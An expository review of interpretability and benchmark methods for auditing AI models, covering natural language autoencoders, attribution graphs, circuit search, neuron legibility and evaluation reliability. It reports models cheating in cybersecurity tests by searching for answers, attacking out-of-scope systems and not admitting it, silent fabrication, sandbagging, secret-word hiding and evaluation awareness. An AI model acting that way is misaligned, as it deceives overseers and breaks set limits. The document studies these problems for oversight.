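Another objection is that the verbaliser may recover some of the nearby text from the activation and then comment on it, as any language model could. The description would then be accurate about the passage but reveal nothing about what the target model did with it.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) shows how well activations could be reconstructed from copied text. A reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that was trained on only the last 12 tokens of a passage, with no description, explained 64% of the variance. An NLA that received activations from 12 positions explained about 80%, and its descriptions repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their descriptions are too short to reproduce the long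 passages used in training, but a verbaliser could get a good score by copying only part of a passage.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, train one model to recover the source text from an activation and a second to answer questions using only the recovered text. If an answer is wrong, a reader can check whether the mistake was already in that text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best version scored 0.625 on questions about the general meaning and 0.623 on questions about details, compared with 0.454 and 0.531 for the best earlier tool.

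The model that scored the answers in this comparison also supplied the rewards during training, so some of the gain may reflect what that model tends to score highly. The recovered texts also became more repetitive. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% before the reward training to 37% in the best version. Even if it worked perfectly, this method would recover only the input, which an auditor usually already has.

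The best evidence against the rewriting objection comes from models whose activations differ when they read the same text. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. They had three copies of each of four base models, one for each of the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". The verbalisers had been trained only on the base models.

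At positions where all three copies had read the same text, which included none of the secret words, the description contained the copy's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time. It contained one of the other secret words at most 2.8% of the time. The difference must have come from the activations, so NLAs can reveal information that is not in the input. But naming a word that fine-tuning has made prominent is easier than explaining why a model made a decision.

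### What a model knows and what it would have done

Bazzani and Mossing designed three tests that are closer to an auditor's work, all using Qwen3-8B. The first checks for knowledge the model does not state when asked. They chose blog posts by people of different ages, prose from different historical periods, and English essays by people with different native languages. They then asked Qwen to identify the age, period or native language, using 32 wordings of each question. In one condition Qwen read the text, and in the other it read only NLA descriptions of activations from several points in the text.

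Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording, so the activations contained information that the model failed to use when asked directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. An auditor with a stronger model may not need an NLA for this kind of information, but an auditor of the most capable model has no stronger one to use.

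The second test measures whether descriptions of activations reveal when a misleading hint caused an error. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct answer, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing then removed the misleading mark and asked again. The hint had influenced Qwen if it now answered correctly, and had made no difference if it gave the same wrong answer. A judge model had to distinguish these two groups using descriptions of the activation at the last square.

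An earlier test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looks similar, but its question is whether the square marks right or wrong answers. A verbaliser could answer that by recovering part of the passage, because it is a fact about the text. Whether the hint caused the error depends on what the model would have done without it. Suppose Qwen chooses the marked answer, B, on two questions. Without the mark, it would choose A on the first and B on the second. The hint mattered only on the first question, but a perfect summary of what Qwen read and answered would describe both cases in the same way.

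Scores on this test improved early in training, but further training and changes to the NLA's design did not affect them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. They cite a study in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. An auditor who can remove the hint and run the model again gets a direct answer, and the researchers used this method to find the correct answers for their test.

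The third test covers silent fabrication. Qwen had to complete office tasks, such as looking up a licence, but a tool it needed was broken. The test kept only cases in which Qwen reliably invented the missing information without disclosing it. Some descriptions of activations from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". In transcripts without fabrication, the judge flagged only about 1% of descriptions.

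This low false-alarm rate is encouraging, but the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use the test to compare versions of the NLA. The transcript also shows that the tool failed, so a verbaliser could partly infer the fabrication from the context. The test doesn't establish that the model knew it was inventing the information at the time.

### Longer training and rewards for true claims

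Better reconstruction did not always make the descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs for 500 steps each. Every score they tracked improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a text's historical period and less likely to mention a plausible method for maths problems that Qwen had to answer without written working. Scores for finding secret words and artificially added concepts continued to rise for most of the training.

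A likely reason is the 150-token limit on descriptions. If quoting a phrase helps the reconstructor more than naming a mathematical technique, training will favour quoting it. A developer who chose the NLA with the highest explained variance could therefore end up with a worse tool for some audits.

Bazzani and Mossing also tried directly rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, using a judge model that compared each description with the passage and several possible continuations. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer errors but became vague. For a passage about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named two other universities, while the version trained for accuracy referred to a "likely university setting".

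Using the reward only for the final 50 steps worked better. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, while vagueness rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the judge's scale. However, the descriptions became less sensitive to artificially added concepts. The judge also neither rewarded nor penalised claims it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the improvement in accuracy may not extend to the claims that matter most in an audit.

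### Do verbalisers work on fine-tuned copies?

Training a new NLA for every fine-tuned version of a model would be expensive. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how well existing NLAs reconstruct activations from these versions. For each of four models, they tested 20 copies fine-tuned to hide a secret word. The table shows the average change in explained variance relative to the original model, on neutral prompts and on prompts about the secret.

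| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts about the secret |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.08 | −0.31 |

The increases may not mean that the NLAs work better on the copies than on the originals, because Blasi Núñez and colleagues divide every error by the variance of the original model's activations. A copy whose activations vary less could score higher for that reason alone. The large drop for Llama is easier to interpret, and it occurred on the prompts where fine-tuning had changed the activations most. The NLA failed altogether on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had been trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

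Reconstruction accuracy is again an imperfect guide to a verbaliser's usefulness. Torrielli and colleagues recovered secret words from fine-tuned models, including the Llama copies, using unchanged verbalisers. A verbaliser may therefore still find a prominent change after light fine-tuning, even when it reconstructs the activations less accurately.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned copy's and gave the difference to the verbaliser. This revealed the secret word for most copies. But "book" appeared often in the descriptions of every copy, whatever its secret was, as did "song" to a lesser extent. Without the other copies for comparison, an auditor could have mistaken one of these words for the secret.

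The method was less successful with broader changes in behaviour. Three copies of Qwen had learned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. Auditing agents using NLA descriptions averaged 2.67 out of 5 for identifying how fine-tuning had changed the models. Agents using activation oracles averaged 3.18, and agents that could only question the models averaged 1.80.

### Treating a description as a hypothesis

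An NLA is most useful when its description leads to a check that does not depend on the NLA. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the model replied in Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. These examples were faulty whether or not the descriptions were right about what the model was thinking.

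*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, recommends a similar approach. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims, and try to confirm findings with other methods before fully trusting them. The results for "book" and "song" show why auditors should also check whether a theme recurs in models where it should be absent.

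Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are least available where auditors most need them, such as when a model may have a hidden goal. One of their examples is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and that making the prompts more realistic generally reduced these mentions. This supports using descriptions to compare sets of prompts, but it does not prove that the model believed it was being tested, because an activation that represented artificial-sounding prompts could produce the same pattern.

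The absence of a theme from the descriptions is even weaker evidence. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but this suspicion did not appear in descriptions of activations right next to those statements. An auditor who relied on the descriptions would have missed a suspicion that was stated in the transcript.

Šekrst and Geld suggest that reports separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains its role, and mark the explanation as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They think a published error rate may be enough for exploratory work, but they want an explanation to pass an intervention test before it enters the record of an audit. Researchers would measure the error rate on claims about the input, which can be checked against the text, so Šekrst and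 Geld propose treating it as a minimum error rate for claims about the model's reasoning.

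## Do the methods scale to frontier models and long agent tasks?

A method can scale to larger models and still fail on longer tasks. NLAs describe one activation at a time, but an agent produces new activations for every token it reads or writes. Even if every description were true, a long task could require more of them than anyone could practically produce or read. Barez and colleagues warn of an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it, which may widen as models grow.

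### What has to scale

Probes scale easily with model size, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether interpretability scales. Suppose a model does about 100 billion multiplications per token, and its activations are 10,000 numbers long. A linear probe at one layer multiplies each of those numbers once, which adds one ten-millionth to the model's computation. A developer could run a thousand probes on every token and add only about 0.01%.

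The number of features is a separate problem. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. A person who spent one minute labelling each would need 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. Language models can write the labels instead, but someone still has to check them.

The methods must also work on behaviour much longer than the single token that most circuit studies explain. They must do this with limited human labour, yet working out what each component of a circuit does has usually taken several researchers a long time.

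Finally, an agent's behaviour depends on things outside the model. Suppose an agent saves a note to a file, clears its context and reads the note several hours later. The two moments are linked only through the file, so researchers cannot find the connection by tracing activations. If the agent hands part of the task to another company's model, the agent's developer may have no access to that model's activations. More computing power would not solve either problem. Researchers would have to combine internal evidence with a log of files, tool calls and messages.

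| Method | Larger models | Longer tasks | Human labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Adds very little computation | Can run on every token | Someone must label examples of each property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Needs a new and usually larger dictionary | Can run on every token, with many active latents each time | Language models can write labels, but someone must check them |
| Circuit search | The number of possible circuits grows exponentially | Usually covers one token of output | People or agents must work out what each component does |
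| Attribution graph | Needs a very large substitute network | One graph per output token | Hours per graph |
| NLA | Needs two more copies of the model | One description per activation or group of activations | Someone must read and check the descriptions |

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, are among the most ambitious attempts to explain how a large commercial model produces a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

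The method replaces the model's MLPs with something easier to read. An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP from its input, using a sparse set of features. A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLPs together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

*predicted MLP output at layer n = sum of the contributions from features at layers 1 to n*

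A concept that matters in ten successive layers can then appear as one feature instead of ten, which shortens the explanation.

The replacement model is the original model with these predictions in place of its MLP outputs. For an 18-layer test model, the largest replacement model produced the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. A small error in an early layer changes the input to every later layer.

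The researchers therefore build a local replacement model to explain the original model's output on a single prompt. They fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction is wrong. If an MLP's output along some direction was 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error term is 3. The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this isn't evidence that the explanation is correct, because the error terms guarantee the match however poor the transcoder is.

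Each feature's direct effect on a later feature is linear when attention is fixed, so the researchers can calculate it exactly within the local model. They draw the features as nodes and the effects as arrows, then remove the least important nodes and arrows. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path leads from "Dallas" through features for Texas to the answer "Austin". The researchers test such paths by changing features in the original model, as in the experiment that replaced the Texas features with California ones.

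Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with arrows going out but none coming in. A reader can see that the missing 3 units pushed the model towards an answer, but not what produced them. If the decisive step lies in an error node, the graph does not explain it. The graph also shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even when it succeeded, its graphs captured only part of the model's computation. This result doesn't estimate how often the method would work on agent transcripts, because most of the prompts were short and the researchers chose many of them to study a particular ability.

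The graphs take a lot of labour and computation. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. The transcoder itself can be larger than the model it explains, because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it can affect. A hypothetical model with 50 layers and 100,000 features per layer would need 100,000 × (50 + 49 + … + 1), or 127.5 million, vectors. If each vector has 5,000 numbers, the output vectors alone have about 640 billion parameters, while an ordinary transformer of the same depth and width has about 15 billion. A smaller dictionary would need fewer parameters but leave more of the model's computation in the error terms.

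### From one token to a plan

An attribution graph can reveal planning over a short distance, in one case about a line of verse. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the end of that line, before the model had written any of the second. Suppressing them made the model end the second line with another word.

A graph treats all the text before its target token as given, including text that the model wrote itself. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and after 6,000 tokens it edits the test instead of the code. A graph for the token that names the test file may lead back to a sentence 2,000 tokens earlier where the agent called the test outdated. Explaining that sentence would take another graph for each of its tokens, and these would lead back to still earlier text. The model also samples its tokens, so it could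 have written something else at many points. A complete set of graphs would explain each step the agent took, but not show whether it would have reached the same result by other paths.

At two hours per graph, explaining 10,000 tokens would take one person about ten years. Most tokens probably don't matter, so researchers could explain only the decisive ones. They could find those with a behavioural experiment, by restarting the agent from different points in the transcript and seeing where the outcome changes.

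### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Some of the computation needed to find circuits may be unavoidable. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between its components, so it has about 2^32,000 possible circuits, a number with more than 9,600 digits, and no search can try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether a cleverer method could always avoid an exhaustive search.

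Many versions of the problem of finding circuits in a network almost certainly have no fast method that works in every case. One version is to find the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that gives the same output as the whole network on a single input. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. Finding a circuit that works on all inputs is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit means ruling out a failure on every possible input. Many versions remain hard when the network has few layers or the circuit is small, and some have no efficient method guaranteed to come close to the best answer.

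These worst-case results show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can succeed on every network, but the networks developers train may not be among the hard cases. Satisfying a set of logical conditions is also NP-hard in general, yet software routinely solves practical instances with millions of variables. The proofs concern MLPs rather than transformers, but transformers contain MLPs, so there is little reason to expect the general case to be easier for transformers.

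An auditor may not need the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues prove that some more modest searches are fast, including one for a sufficient circuit with at least one indispensable neuron. But failing to find a small circuit for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that none exists. This matters most when someone has deliberately built a network to hide its mechanism.

Practical methods therefore look for good circuits without promising the best. Most need a new search for each behaviour. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, trained a small network to do the searching. For each behaviour, a standard method first picks GPT-2 small's 3,000 most promising connections, and the network then removes connections in batches while checking how well the remaining circuit matches the model. Khadka trained the network on twelve behaviours and applied it unchanged to seven new ones. Its circuit for choosing the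 right pronoun had 628 connections and a faithfulness score of 0.997. Its circuit for a simple logical argument had 1,175 connections and scored only 0.826, but a little further training cut the circuit to 290 connections and raised the score to 0.920.

The result suggests that some of the work of finding one circuit can be reused to find the next. Reuse does not yet save anything, since separate searches still found smaller circuits more efficiently. Khadka automated only the search, so someone still has to work out what the connections do.

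### Reading a million-token run

NLAs avoid the search for circuits, but they are slow. Bazzani and Mossing call the cost of applying them to every token of a long transcript a major weakness. Suppose a run contains a million tokens and each description is 100 tokens long:

- One description per token makes 100 million tokens of explanation. The verbaliser is a copy of the target model, so it has to generate 100 tokens for every token in the run. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read the result.
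- One description per 256 tokens makes about 3,900 descriptions, or 390,000 tokens. A person could read these in about 20 hours.

To get one description for many tokens, Bazzani and Mossing scale each activation to the same length, average the activations over a window and give the average to the verbaliser. Averaging weakens brief signals but preserves lasting ones. A signal with strength 1 at only one of 256 positions has strength 1/256, or about 0.004, in the average. A signal with strength 1 at every position keeps that strength, while unrelated content tends to cancel out. For example, if each position also contains unrelated content of strength 4, in a direction independent of those at other positions, the strength of that content in the average is only about 4/√256, or 0.25. The lasting signal is then four times stronger than the unrelated content, although it was four times weaker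 at each position.

In experiments on Qwen3-8B, wider windows hurt in one setting and helped in another. In the models that hide a secret word, the descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and the NLA revealed it less often as the window widened. In the office tasks where Qwen invented missing information, descriptions from any point in the invented passage were about equally likely to mention the invention. Wider windows helped in these tasks until they extended past the passage into ordinary text.

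Bazzani and Mossing then trained an NLA with activations averaged over windows of up to 256 tokens in a quarter of the examples. With wide windows, it was better than an otherwise similar NLA at finding secret words and artificially added concepts. The two did about equally well on most tests of single activations.

The fabrication test was easier than a real audit in one important way, because the researchers knew where the invented information was and centred the window on it. An auditor would have to divide the whole transcript into windows, and many would contain only part of a suspicious passage. Bazzani and Mossing also sampled 48 descriptions per window and measured how many revealed the fabrication. Doing the same for every window in the million-token run would produce nearly 19 million tokens of explanation instead of 390,000.

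No single window width suits every signal. An auditor could use wide windows throughout and add single-token descriptions where important information often appears, such as at the start of each turn. In a run with 1,000 turns, these descriptions would add only 100,000 tokens. This approach would still miss a brief signal in an unexpected place, such as a momentary decision to conceal an error.

### Automating the researcher

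AI agents might be able to read the explanations and run the experiments when there are too many for people. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses about its role and designed experiments to test them, using the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. It made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched the published ones.

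The agent often agreed with the human researchers, but not consistently. Although it could design its own experiments, it did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations in one step. This measure scores only final answers, so it does not count the agent's tests of hypotheses on new kinds of prompt, which the simpler system could not run.

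The published answers were sometimes doubtful too. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published description would have scored better than one that noticed the problem.

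A more serious problem is that Claude had seen some of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed the types of heads, their layers and positions, and their roles. During the analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original terms, so a reader of its reports would have had little reason to suspect recall. For another task, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one without running any experiments.

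Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled versions to find out how much recall contributed. Performance on IOI changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then fell sharply. Claude must therefore have used the evidence to some extent. Its stable performance at lower noise levels could have come from detecting the pattern despite the noise or from remembering the answer.

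Haklay and colleagues also tried an evaluation that needs no published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping should put heads together when swapping them has little effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human grouping for IOI in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and random groupings averaged −0.28. On a task where a 7-billion-parameter Llama model must track which object is in which box, the human grouping scored 0.17 and the agent's groupings averaged −0.13.

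This test can reveal poor groupings, but a coherent group may still have the wrong label. It may also penalise heads that do the same job in different layers, since each may depend on how information is represented at its layer. Researchers will need better tests of this kind to use agents on frontier models, because there will usually be no published circuit to compare with. High agreement on GPT-2 small is weak evidence that an agent can explain a mechanism nobody has studied.

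### Are large networks easier to read than they seem?

Many of these difficulties come from the belief that a network's own neurons are too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire challenged that belief in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. If he is right, researchers could study the neurons directly, without sparse autoencoders and transcoders or the errors they introduce.

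Cammarata's evidence begins with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network that helped to convince researchers that superposition was common. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed to have a clear meaning. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller ones, a single neuron might respond to all cars, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car. On the superposition account, the shortage of neurons in the smaller versions should have forced unrelated concepts to share a neuron.

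The essay offers another explanation of neurons that seem to have several unrelated meanings. The meanings may be connected by how the neuron developed during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who examined this neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but leaves the details to a companion paper.

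*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters that sends each token to only a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Research agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

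The simulation is the better evidence, because it tests whether the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the model depends on. Distinguishing activating passages from random text is much easier, and sparse autoencoders trained on random networks have also done well on similar tests. Tigges and colleagues claim less than the essay's title suggests. They accept that some neurons have several roles, and they can describe strong activations more precisely than weak ones.

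Independent work supports part of the case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking program and the Gospels, but in both cases it adds the name "John". In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so an explanation can be long even when each neuron in it is easy to understand.

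*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In all four families of models that are not divided into experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that runs on every token. When that expert's neurons are included, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%.

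Other researchers doubt the essay's wider conclusion. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

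Studying neurons directly would still remove one obstacle, because agents would have to describe each neuron only once and could reuse the descriptions for every transcript. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, far fewer than the 30 million features in Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a million-token run of that Gemma model would involve about 286 billion important neuron activations, and researchers would still need a way to find the few that explain what the model did. Outside researchers also cannot check whether the leading closed models are equally legible, and testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether these techniques work on their secret architectures.

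## What can behavioural benchmarks show, and what do they miss?

Behavioural benchmarks need no access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can run them on closed models with secret architectures. They also test the whole agent, including its harness and tools, and researchers don't have to explain how the agent works first.

Benchmarks are also easy to repeat on new models, whereas researchers usually have to search for circuits or train sparse autoencoders again for each one. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reused 37 benchmarks that an earlier study had run on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them.

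### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an agent completes *n* independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n*

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, researchers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.1%. An agent that failed at that rate would fail 1,000 times a day if it performed a million tasks daily. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

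This calculation requires no knowledge of the mechanism, but it assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the grader detects every failure. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 tasks repeated 30 times each, and the agent either always or never fails on a given task. The trials then provide only as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 3%. If the benchmark leaves out a kind of task that makes up 2% of the agent's real work, the agent could fail at all of it and still pass every trial. If the grader misses half of the failures, the original bound doubles to 0.2%.

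### Leaked answers and shortcuts

A model can get the right answer without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. One cause is contamination, where test questions or answers leak into the training data and the model recalls the answer instead of working it out. The interpretability agent had this advantage because it already knew the published IOI circuit.

Test designers can reduce contamination by keeping questions private, but testing a closed model still sends the questions to its developer's servers. Keeping questions private also does not stop an agent with internet access from looking for answers during the test.

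The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found this and other shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model must find hidden text in a simulated network while following rules about which systems and actions are in scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut to the goal as cheating. A language model read the transcripts and flagged these cases. Every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat, by searching for solutions online, attacking systems other than the target or probing the test software for the answer.

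Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability, which suggests that they depend heavily on how developers train the models. Asking the models about it afterwards was unreliable, because they did not always acknowledge what they had done and said it was wrong in less than half of cases.

AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no case where its reviewers missed cheating that inflated a published result. The review takes time, and reviewers can still miss cheating. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. Cheating makes a capability score too high, but it is also evidence about safety, because an agent that ignores the limits set in a test may also ignore those set in real use.

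### Faulty scoring

Scoring mistakes can make a trend appear where none exists. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such mistake in an OpenAI test of whether a monitor can detect sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, from a model's written reasoning. For each question, the researchers sampled the model 30 times with a change to the prompt that might induce sandbagging and 30 times without it. They then kept the questions on which the change seemed to increase sandbagging.

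If the change has no effect, it will still seem to have one on about half the questions, by chance. Late in one training run, the model had largely stopped sandbagging, but many of these chance results remained in the test. The monitor lost points for failing to detect sandbagging that had not happened, so the model's reasoning appeared to have become harder to monitor.

Guan and colleagues corrected this by using 60% of the samples to select questions with a convincing effect and the other 40% to calculate the score. If they had used the same samples for both, a question that passed the selection by luck would have looked just as good in the score. With the correction, too few questions remained late in the run to report a score.

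### Saturation and the harness

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them or show how much more they can do. This was a problem for the study of GPT-6 Astra, which aimed to estimate how long a problem could take a person before the model's success rate without written reasoning fell to 50%. The usual method is to fit a curve to success rates, which fall as problems get longer. But GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long problems to show where it would start to fail.

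The first estimate was 150 minutes, with almost no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed the model would score zero on all of them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes. Their final judgement was "probably around 15-40 mins". However, one reader questioned the basis for the assumed zeros, and the researchers agreed that they need real tests with longer problems.

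ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, went from very hard for AI models to nearly saturated in eight months. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported.

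The perfect score came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard harness, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar gap that GPT-6 Astra had shown in September.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
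|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

On the adapted harness, the newer model seems almost no better than the older one because there was only a tenth of a point left to gain, but it scored 7.6 points higher on the standard harness. Changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37.2 points, nearly five times as much as changing the model did. Limited thinking time does not explain the gap, since the lower score came from a run at maximum reasoning effort, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

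Memory is a more likely explanation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with a harness that preserved its reasoning between steps and condensed long histories. The model's score tripled, and it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

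The title of Constantin's article goes too far, because GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even without the adapted harness. Which score is more useful depends on the decision, and neither is the model's true score. Using the same harness for every model makes their scores easier to compare. The higher score is the safer guide to whether a model could do something dangerous, since users may build a better harness than the testers did. For the same reason, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

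### When the model recognises the test

The 3/n bound assumes that test situations resemble real use. This assumption may fail if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The model may then behave differently in tests than in real use, even if the two look the same to researchers.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes recognising a test from "evaluation invariance", which is how consistently a model behaves whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model could recognise every test and still be perfectly invariant, so a developer needs to measure both.

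Models now commonly recognise that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In Anthropic's own audit, investigators with interpretability tools judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The 96% and 43% figures measure different things, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on it. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

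Suppose a model recognises 96% of 3,000 trials as tests and never fails when it does. Only the other 120 trials provide evidence about how it behaves when it believes a situation is real. If it fails none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate in such situations is 3/120, or 2.5%, instead of the 0.1% calculated from all 3,000 trials. Even the 2.5% bound assumes that those 120 trials are typical of real use.

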